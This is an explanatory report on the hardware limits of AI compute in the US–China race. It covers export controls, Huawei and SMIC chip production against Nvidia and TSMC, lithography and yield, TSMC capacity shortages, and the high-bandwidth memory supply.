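# Hardware limits on catching up in AI, and the national-security race to build the largest computers

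## Computing power, hardware limits and what it means to catch up

Compute is the computing power people use to train, run and improve AI systems. It comes from specialised chips that only a handful of companies can make. To produce a leading model, these chips also need fast memory, electricity, cooling and links to one another. Most of this hardware is in the United States. China has the second-largest share, but it is far smaller. Since October 2022, the US government has used export controls (rules that ban sales abroad or require a licence for them) to stop China from getting the most advanced AI chips. Whether a hardware shortage really holds back a country or company that is behind depends partly on policy and partly on manufacturing and physics, and the answer differs by component.

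On 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule took effect that covers certain overseas data centres renting large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Until now, Chinese models have trailed American ones by only around six months, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Tencent's president has told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models will slow down. Lin also cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the developer Zhipu may delay the release of its GLM-5.5 model from November to early 2027 or later. This delay is weak evidence of the rule's effect so far, since one late model can have many causes.

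### Chips, machines and the firms that make them

In this report, "AI chip" means a packaged processor built to do enormous amounts of arithmetic in parallel. The package contains one or more logic dies, which do the calculating, and stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM.

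Engineers network many such chips into a cluster that can work on a single job. A job that produces a new model is called a training run, and it can take weeks or months. Using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. A training run takes far more compute than any single use of the model, but a company with many customers also needs a lot of compute for inference.

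Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In China, Huawei is the leading designer of AI chips. It increasingly depends on SMIC, the country's main foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs. CXMT is China's largest memory maker and has only recently started on HBM.

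### What the useful work adds up to

The amount of computing that anyone gets out of this hardware is a product of four numbers:

useful compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that rate actually used × time

A FLOP, the unit of computation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The third factor accounts for idle time. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

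Suppose a leader trains a model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s and kept 40% busy. The run takes about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A follower has a quarter as many chips, each half as fast, and keeps them only 30% busy because its software is less mature. No single handicap makes its machine more than four times slower, but they multiply, so together they make it almost eleven times slower. The same training run would take 1,067 days, or nearly three years, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. To finish in 100 days, the follower would need about 267,000 of its slower chips, along with the factory output to make them and the power and cabling to run them.

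IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 27% from faster chips and 33% from longer training runs. Runs can only get so long, for the reason just given in the follower's case.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia in 2026, because it makes a quarter as many chips and each is about a seventh as fast. The paper compares different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The estimate measures theoretical capacity and leaves out the share of it that users actually get. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind these estimates, thinks this share is probably lower for Huawei than for Nvidia because Huawei's software is less developed.

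Raw FLOP/s figures are harder still to compare, because a chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares 2.21 million H100s at the big American laboratories with a Chinese government target of 300 exaflops (300 quintillion operations a second) and finds a thirtyfold American lead. It counts each H100 as 4 petaflops, or 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's comparison of the H100 with Huawei's newest chip implies about half that at 8-bit precision, and the CSIS paper does not give the precision behind the Chinese target, so the thirtyfold figure could be off by a large factor in either direction.

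The identity also fits training better than inference. Serving a model depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory and exchange data with neighbouring chips, which FLOP/s does not capture. A November entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew by a factor of 4.6 in one year, while plain compute grew by a factor of 2.6.

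### Three kinds of limit

Some limits are physical. Signals cannot travel faster than light, a chip turns the electricity it uses into heat, and a transistor cannot be smaller than the atoms it is made of. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes fabrication as already approaching the scale of individual atoms. Designers have also cut numerical precision from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little or no room for further cuts. These limits apply to everyone, but the leader reaches them first. A follower still has years of improvements ahead, which it knows are possible because someone else has already made them.

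Industrial limits come from factories, tools and skills that take years to build. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, a new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had come out. Earlier gluts had made them cautious, and had cut the number of significant memory makers from over 20 in the 1990s to three. Those decisions led to the 2026 shortage, and money spent now does little to relieve it until the new factories open.

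A political limit is a control that a government imposes, usually on a rival. It can change quickly. Washington extended its controls to Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. Unlike a physical limit, a political one can also be evaded. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) claim from their own data that Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China despite the restrictions. The follower's own government sometimes adds limits too. China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which Washington had approved for sale, to push local companies towards domestic chips.

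In practice, these kinds of limits overlap. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, a political limit, so China has to develop its own, an industrial one. Epoch AI doubts that this effort will succeed before 2030. Memory faces both limits too. CXMT now makes HBM3, a generation that Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022, but the Hindustan Times article puts its yield (the share of output that works) at a fifth. Lifting the controls would not solve the problem immediately, because long-term contracts have already tied up much of the foreign HBM supply that Huawei would be trying to buy.

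### Whom the limit stops

A hardware limit that stops only the follower widens the gap between it and the leader. If the leader reaches the limit first and the follower still has room to grow, the gap narrows. If the limit stops both, the gap stays the same.

Epoch AI finds that the compute in AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Suppose a leader produces 25 times as much compute as a follower. If the leader's output stopped growing and the follower's kept growing at that rate, the follower would catch up in three and a half years. If both kept growing at that rate, the ratio would stay at 25 and the follower would stay three and a half years behind. Somala and Bye, who model the chips in much more detail, expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia. If the follower's output grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year while the leader's grew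 by 2.5, the ratio would rise from 25 to about 42 in twelve months.

A leader who complains of shortages is not necessarily losing ground. CNAS calls chip production a "binding constraint" on American companies, meaning that they would build faster if they could get more chips. But they are still building very fast. CNAS puts the growth in production of AI compute at more than threefold a year. The shortage's effect on the gap depends on whose growth it slows more.

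Catching up also depends on whether the follower has everything else it needs. In 2025 CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* named electricity as by far the most pressing American need. OpenAI, a large buyer of computing power, supported that research, but CNAS agrees that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, before the main constraint became chips. China's abundant energy might have given it an opening, but spare electricity was not much use without enough good chips.

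When the United States and China rely on the same factories, they compete for a limited supply of chips. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of the H200 to China, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to newer chips that American firms had already ordered. CNAS cites this shift in arguing for tighter export controls, and the argument holds as long as the factories are full. Latecomers in the United States also struggle to get manufacturing capacity. Google has reportedly been unable to meet its 2026 target for AI chips because it did not secure enough, and customers have booked TSMC's next generation of production through 2028.

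### Caught up in what?

"China is catching up" can mean at least four things, and the published ratios vary so much largely because they measure different ones.

In chips, Huawei is about four years behind. Its best processor of 2026 has roughly half the arithmetic performance of the H100 of 2022.

Estimates of the US lead over China in total compute depend on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of seven to one. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one, but it counted weak and strong chips equally and left out smuggled chips. Neither figure for China includes the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that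 these supply nearly a quarter of China's compute, so a count by location understates what Chinese developers can use.

CSIS argues that national totals are the wrong measure, because a country with a third of its rival's chips could put enough of them in one place to match the rival's biggest machine. It thought China could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, which had about 100,000 chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the cooling units visible in satellite photographs to estimate how much power Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia could take, then calculated how many of the chips Huawei was selling at the time it could run. They estimate that about 113,000 chips are in operation. That is more than CSIS's 100,000, but it amounts to only 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range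 from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, now has about 14 times as much computing power. Only two other Chinese sites that they examined seem likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. China could have a hidden cluster (CSIS suggests aluminium smelters as cover for the electricity use), but it would have to be very large to change this comparison.

The gap looks smallest in model quality. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that Chinese models may fall behind their competitors by up to nine months. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews), a Russian-language summary of the Institute for Progress study, reports a lag of about six and a half months despite a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute. The study attributes the small lag partly to distillation, which means training a model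 on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can give a follower a good model, but the follower still needs its own chips to run that model for millions of users.

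## Making the processor: lithography, yield and factory capacity

A country that cannot buy the best AI chips has to make its own, and that starts with printing circuits onto silicon. The factory builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and a lens projects a shrunken image onto the film. Developer fluid washes away the exposed parts of the film, plasma etches the material underneath, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. The transistors lie at the bottom, with a dozen or more layers of metal wiring above them.

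### Why wavelength matters

A standard formula in optics gives the finest lines that a machine can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength / NA

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so half the pitch is roughly the width of a line. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus onto the wafer. The factor k depends on the film, the mask and the lighting, and for a single exposure it cannot go below 0.25.

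Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light. The best ones, immersion machines, hold water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. With k at 0.28, close to its minimum, they print lines 40 nm wide at a pitch of 80 nm. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light. Most have an NA of only 0.33, but even with a less demanding k of 0.4, they print lines about 16 nm wide.

Process node names such as "7nm" label generations of manufacturing technology and don't measure these sizes. The tightest wiring on a 7nm-class chip has a pitch several times 7nm.

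A maker without EUV can still produce pitches below 80 nm by building one layer in several passes, a technique called multipatterning. The most direct way is to split a dense pattern between two or more masks and print them one after another, so that each set of lines falls in the gaps left by the last. The machine has to align the masks to within a few nanometres. In another method, the factory prints a line at a width it can print easily, grows a thin film on both sides and removes the original line. This leaves two thin walls in place of one line, which halves the pitch. Doing this twice quarters it.

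The Cnews.cz article *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* estimates that quadruple exposure makes the exposure step take at least four times as long per wafer, which is about right for four separate masks. The film method needs fewer main exposures, but it adds rounds of deposition and etching, plus extra masks to trim the lines. With either method, the wafer spends longer in the factory, costs more and has more chances for something to go wrong.

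### How far SMIC has got with DUV

The best public evidence on SMIC's methods comes from a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes on N+3, its most advanced process in production. For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open the processor and photographed its layers with an electron microscope. The middle layers of wiring have a pitch of 80 to 82 nm, which a single DUV exposure can print. Two lower layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are consistent with one round of pitch halving. The lowest layer, at 32.5 nm, needs two rounds. The transistors' fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, are also about 32 nm apart, which would be a quarter of an original 128 nm pitch.

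The resulting density is 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, a process several generations old. TSMC uses EUV for N6, and its wiring layers need no quadruple patterning. SMIC made up part of the difference through layout, for example by placing each gate's electrical contact directly above the transistor instead of beside it.

The 32.5 nm pitch is also tighter than the 36 nm that Intel currently ships on 18A, its newest process. Ahmad and Wagner call the pitch a cherry-picked metric, because the lowest wiring layer only makes short connections inside a cell and is one of many factors in how good a process is. Their performance figures are much less favorable to Huawei. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Kirin core. Part of the gap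 comes from Huawei's core designs, which are a few generations old, and part from the process.

SMIC probably has room for one or two more process generations. A future N+4 could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5nm generation, but at least one more layer of wiring would need quadruple patterning. N+5 could reach about 164 million if SMIC moved some of the wiring to the back of the wafer. TSMC's current 3nm-class process already reaches 224 million. Epoch AI (2026) expects TSMC to keep roughly a twofold lead in density through 2030, because both companies will keep improving.

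### Defects and the size of the die

A speck of dust or a misaligned mask can ruin a die. If defects fall at random across the wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre, then a die of area A has A × D defects on average. The chance that it has none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield. Because area is in the exponent, large dies suffer far more than small ones. The largest die that a lithography machine can print in one piece is about 8.5 cm². For a die of 8 cm², a defect density of 0.05 per cm² gives a yield of 67%, and a density of 0.2 gives only 20%. Four times as many defects leave less than a third as many working chips.

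| Defects per cm² | Phone chip (1.4 cm²) | Medium die (4 cm²) | Very large die (8 cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93% | 82% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 67% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 45% | 20% |
| 0.26 | 69% | 35% | 12% |

Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies undamaged than the formula predicts. Designers can also often switch off a damaged part of a chip and sell the rest as a slower product.

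Foundries do not publish their yields, so outsiders rely on estimates. Tom's Hardware, citing a report on chip subsidies, puts SMIC's yields at 25% to 46% at 7nm and as low as 20% at 5nm, compared with up to 90% at TSMC, Samsung and Intel. These figures are hard to compare because they don't include die sizes. At 0.1 defects per cm², a 1 cm² die yields 90% and an 8 cm² die yields 45%, so the best figures for SMIC and its rivals could in principle come from the same production line. SMIC's lines almost certainly do have more defects than TSMC's, but these percentages don't show how many more. Tom's Hardware also cites a Bloomberg figure that is more informative because it refers to large AI dies. It puts the yield at about 20% for the biggest dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, on the older N+2 process. If those dies are close to 8 cm², SMIC has about 0.2 defects per cm².

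Huawei seems to have designed around the problem by using smaller dies. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 6.65 cm² each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The Ascend 950 of 2026 depends much more on SMIC, and its two dies are only about 4 cm² each. At 0.26 defects per cm² (the bottom row of the table), the smaller size alone would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, but it also leaves each chip with 40% less silicon to compute with.

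In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* judged N+3 good enough for phones but not for data-centre chips, because the yield on large dies would be too low. Epoch AI nevertheless says Huawei makes the 950 on N+3. The 950's smaller dies may explain how both can be right, though a company with no choice of supplier can also put a chip into production at a yield that would be ruinous for other companies. TrendForce, a market research firm, still rated N+2 as the most stable and highest-yielding of China's advanced processes.

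### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

The estimate that Nvidia produces 25 times as much compute as Huawei comes from a model of Huawei's memory supply. Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source of memory could support in 2026: 750,000 Ascend 950s with ordinary, slower memory, 430,000 older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 240,000 Ascend 950s with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. The total of 1.5 million chips agrees with a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's shipping plans. A similar model, based on Nvidia's share of the world's HBM, gives Nvidia 5.9 million chips.

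On 4-bit numbers, Huawei's Ascend 950 can do 2 × 10^15 operations per second and Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 × 10^15, almost seven times as many. Epoch AI weights each company's chips by speed, mostly 8-bit speed, and estimates Huawei's total at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei's share is a little under 4%, and at most 6% at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges.

The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. They rest on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and Epoch AI calls them speculative. But they hardly affect the conclusion, because even if smuggled HBM supported five times as many 950s as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would make about 1.8 million chips instead of 1.5 million. Price matters more. If the better version of the 950 sells for about $20,000, which is a guess, and Nvidia's B300 sells for $40,000, the B300 provides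 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

The 25-to-one ratio also leaves out chips from other companies, so it is not the ratio between the two countries' production. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and analysts expected Google to get about three million.

Huawei's earlier roadmap doubled performance in each of the next two generations, which would make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the 950. In September 2026 Huawei presented a faster schedule, and Somala and Bye put the new target at a sevenfold gain over two generations. Very little of this can come from denser transistors, since the move from N+3 to N+4 adds only about 20%. Huawei will have to use larger dies, put more of them in each package, and redesign its circuits for low-precision numbers. Larger dies lower yield, and a package with more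 parts has more ways to fail, and each failure costs more.

Nvidia uses the same methods and starts from denser silicon. On the earlier roadmap, the 970 would roughly match Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI expects the gap per chip to reach 17.5 to one in 2027. The ratio can widen while the lag stays at four years because Nvidia now improves more in four years than it used to. Even with the faster schedule, Somala and Bye do not expect the lag to shrink before 2030.

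### Does SMIC have enough capacity?

SMIC is short of capacity, but the shortage probably didn't limit Huawei's AI chip production in 2026. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called the estimate conservative. Epoch AI's count implies about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which need 2.14 million working dies. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 140 of these dies. If 35% work, each wafer provides about 50, and Huawei needs about 43,000 wafers for the year. That is less than one month of SMIC's capacity on SemiAnalysis's figures. Packaging failures would raise the number of wafers needed by perhaps a quarter.

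This fits Epoch AI's finding that memory was Huawei's tightest constraint. Poor yield also raises the number of wafers needed. At a 90% yield, the same chips would take about 17,000 wafers.

Other customers want those wafers too, including for phone processors, which SMIC makes on the same lines. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, regard SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and could not fully meet demand. That figure covers all its factories, however, and SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the surge in demand mostly to power-management parts and other components, not AI processors. If China solves its memory problem,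 Huawei and its competitors will want far more logic dies, and SMIC's advanced lines could become the bottleneck.

SMIC, Hua Hong and manufacturers linked to Huawei want to raise output at 7nm and below from under 20,000 to 100,000 in two years and to 500,000 by 2030, according to Nikkei Asia's sources, as summarized on the Russian site vc.ru. The summary mixes up chips and wafers, so only the proportions are of much use: at least fivefold in two years and 25-fold by 2030. If the starting figure means wafers a month, it is also well below SemiAnalysis's. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, on the government's orders. Controls aimed at SMIC alone will be less effective once other companies can run its processes.

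### China's own lithography machines

An expansion on that scale needs many more immersion DUV machines. China cannot import EUV machines, and Dutch export rules restrict some of the better DUV models. Until 2026, no Chinese company mass-produced an immersion machine.

In July 2026 Reuters named Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a little-known state-owned firm, as the company behind China's first home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools. The Information had reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT as the first customers. The Reuters source, quoted in The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), said the machine still needs testing and is far from matching ASML's.

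One month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had said that China would not have immersion DUV at commercial scale until around the mid-2030s. A ChinaTechNews article, *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026), treats the July reports as an embarrassment for that forecast, which seems premature because five untested machines are not commercial scale and ASML had 98.7% of the market. Still, a first batch in 2026 makes a wait of nine more years seem unlikely, unless the machines prove unreliable or production stalls. In the meantime, the new machines are most useful as a backup if Western governments stop ASML from selling or servicing the machines that Chinese factories depend on.

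EUV is much further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine. The government wanted working chips from it in 2028, but Reuters' sources considered 2030 more likely. Volume production needs many machines that run day and night, so it would come long after the first chips. Epoch AI's view that Chinese EUV will not matter until after 2030 is therefore compatible with either date.

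### LogicFolding

Huawei can stack transistors if SMIC cannot print them closer together. In May 2026 its semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, announced a technique called LogicFolding. She said it would give Huawei 1.4nm-class chips by 2031 without EUV, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). TSMC expects to reach that generation in 2028 or 2029.

LogicFolding divides a block of circuitry between two dies and joins them face to face with hybrid bonds, which fuse tiny copper pads on one die directly to those on the other. Hybrid bonds can sit much closer together than the solder bumps that hold a stack of memory, so even connections inside a single block can run from one die to the other. A short vertical connection replaces a longer wire across the chip, which reduces delay and power use. Because the slowest path limits a chip's clock speed, shortening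 that path lets the chip run faster. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, the 2026 Kirin, has 54% more transistors for its footprint, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed.

Huawei calculates density by counting the transistors in both layers of a folded chip and dividing by the area of one layer. Ahmad and Wagner convert Huawei's roadmap to a common scale and get 295 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031. Counted the same way, AMD's stacked MI450X has 460 million in 2026. Huawei's transistors remain at the 5–7nm level, so a folded chip would still use more power and cost more than a true 1.4nm one.

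Yield is the harder problem. A factory that bonds whole wafers together cannot choose which dies to pair, and a stack works only if both of its dies do. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, a 70% yield for a die of 1.37 cm², the size of a phone chip, so about half of the two-die stacks are good. At the same defect density, fewer than 2% of stacks made from 8 cm² dies would be good, even with no bonding failures. Testing the dies first and stacking only the good ones keeps bad dies from ruining good ones, but the machine then has to place each die separately. Heat is also a bigger problem for AI chips, since a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip hundreds.

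Huawei will practise LogicFolding on phone chips first, and the first Ascend to use it is due in 2030. China has some advantages in chip stacking. Its packaging industry is large and experienced, the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, and export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines. But Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic dies in 2028, in its Feynman generation, on a 1.6nm-class process. That would give its chips nearly four times the density of the Ascend chips of the same year. LogicFolding could keep Huawei improving after SMIC can no longer fit more transistors on a flat chip, but it is unlikely to bring Huawei level with Nvidia, which will have started stacking earlier and with better transistors.

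### TSMC's full lines

Wafer supply limits how many chips Nvidia can produce. TSMC's 3nm lines, which make Nvidia's Rubin chips and many competing chips, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. CNAS reports that they have run near or above 100% since late 2025, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that demand for advanced chips was about three times what the company could make. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

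AI companies had avoided this limit for years by outbidding phone makers, who used to take most of the advanced wafers. That worked while AI chips were a small part of the total, but as their share grew, fewer wafers were left to bid away from other buyers. TSMC also reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case demand for AI collapses.

New factories take years to build, and TSMC's customers are booking capacity very early. TSMC's investment in Arizona totals $165 billion. The first factory there already makes 4nm chips, and customers have booked all the capacity of the fourth, although its construction had not begun by May 2026.

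For these reasons CNAS called chip production the binding constraint that month. Much of its evidence is statements by executives, who may have reasons to talk about shortages because suppliers want higher prices and AI companies want to explain their usage limits. Rental prices are stronger evidence of a shortage. An H100 cost more to rent in spring 2026 than several years earlier, although a chip of that age would normally have become much cheaper. The constraint also differs by company. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, and limited capacity for packaging, the step that joins logic and memory, reportedly cut Google's expected 2026 output from four million chips to three million.

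CNAS expected the shortage to last at least through the end of 2026, and Wei said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027. In November, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the prevailing view in the industry was that a severe shortage in 2027 would last until the middle or second half of 2028. Computing chips could stay scarce even after that, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026). Global Times is Chinese state media, and Zhao's company sells wafers, but the forecast is consistent with the time it takes to build factories.

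TSMC's limit slows Nvidia's growth but does not stop it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. It also modelled a case very generous to Huawei, in which Chinese memory production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030 and Nvidia's output stops growing after 2028. In that case, Nvidia would still make about seven times as much compute as Huawei in 2030.

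## High-bandwidth memory

Memory held back Huawei's AI chip production in 2026 more than SMIC's wafers did. AI chips need unusually fast memory because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. There are far too many parameters to fit on the logic die, so they are stored in memory next to it, and the arithmetic units sit idle until the data arrives.

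### The bandwidth bound

Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver per second. For a single user, it puts a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second = bandwidth / bytes read per token

Huawei designed the Ascend 950 in two versions, with the same logic dies but different memory. *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*, from Tom's Hardware, gives the 950DT a bandwidth of 4 TB/s (4 trillion bytes a second) and the 950PR 1.6 TB/s. If a model reads 37 billion parameters for each token, at one byte per parameter, the 950DT can produce at most about 108 tokens a second for one user, and the 950PR about 43.

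The arithmetic takes almost no time compared with reading the parameters. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 74 billion operations. The 950 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers and would finish in 0.07 milliseconds. Reading the parameters takes the DT 9.25 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Splitting the model over several chips raises the maximum number of tokens per second, since each chip reads only its own part, but then the chips have to wait for one another.

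Real chips don't reach the bound. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips, with one user at a time. The L4, which has the slowest memory, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, and the H100 only 27%. With models this small, fixed delays probably take up a larger share of the time on chips with faster memory. Faster memory still helped, but by much less than the specifications suggest.

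Chip designers call this mismatch the memory wall. According to TrendForce, the computing power of graphics processors rose 60,000-fold over 20 years, while the bandwidth of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers and phones, rose only about 100-fold.

### What many users change

Companies usually batch users together, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for everyone's next token. With 125 users, the DT's arithmetic takes as long as its memory reads, and the chip produces about 13,500 tokens a second while each user still gets 108. The PR needs about 310 users to reach the same total, and each of them gets 43. Based on these factors alone, slower memory would make answers slower but would not reduce a busy chip's total output.

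But the chip must also read each user's KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new one. If each cache takes up half a gigabyte, serving 125 users means reading 99.5 GB per step instead of 37. The DT's output drops to about 5,000 tokens a second and the PR's to about 2,000, so the gap in output again matches the gap in bandwidth. Adding users would not help the PR much, because its 128 GB of memory would be full at about 180. Batching also reduces memory reads less in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, since different users' tokens need different parameters.

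Reading a prompt needs much less memory bandwidth than writing an answer, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so one pass through the parameters serves thousands of tokens. Huawei sells the PR for this stage, called prefill. Epoch AI thinks it did so to save its scarce HBM for the DT, which is meant for writing the answer. Using weaker memory for prefill is sensible, but reasoning models write long chains of tokens before they answer, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this shifts more of the load to the writing stage, which depends on bandwidth.

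### Building a stack

HBM gets its speed from many short connections. A stack of HBM3E, the generation before the newest, has 1,024 data connections that each carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second, or about 1.2 TB/s in total. The figures are from Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

The maker starts with DRAM wafers. It etches deep holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to make vertical wires, called through-silicon vias. Then it grinds the wafer until it is 30 to 50 micrometres thick, thinner than a typical human hair. It cuts the wafer into dies, tests them, stacks eight or twelve good ones on a base die and joins them with tiny solder bumps. SK Hynix tacks each die in place with heat, then heats the finished stack to complete the joints and fills the gaps with liquid resin. CXMT has chosen the same method.

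The stack then goes beside the logic die on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. The memory cannot sit farther away on the circuit board because thousands of wires have to connect it to the logic die.

High-bandwidth memory adds only about 19 materials steps to the roughly 700 for ordinary DRAM, according to Applied Materials' *HBM*. The company's *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* describes why those steps are hard. The dies are so thin that they bend easily, and a bent die can end up misaligned or badly bonded. An unrepairable fault in one die ruins the whole stack, as Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* explains. Bonding can also go wrong even when every die has passed its test.

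If each layer is good with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability p^n. SK Hynix reportedly gets yields of about 70% and CXMT 20% to 30%. For eight layers, a 70% yield means each layer succeeds about 96% of the time, and a 25% yield means about 84%. So CXMT may be closer to SK Hynix in each bonding step than in final yield. But taller stacks widen the difference. With twelve layers and the same success rates per layer, SK Hynix would get 59% and CXMT 12%.

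### China's stockpile and CXMT

Until 2026 Huawei could rely mostly on foreign HBM. SemiAnalysis counts 13 million stacks that China obtained, mostly before the US ban on sales took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the ban's announcement and the deadline. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would not be able to make a million AI chips in 2026. It expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI later estimated that 240,000 chips would use Chinese HBM, but these are newer chips that need only half as many stacks each, so CXMT has probably made fewer stacks than SemiAnalysis expected. Huawei is still on course for 1.5 million chips, mainly because half of them use slower memory, an option SemiAnalysis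 had dismissed as unsuitable for the leading models.

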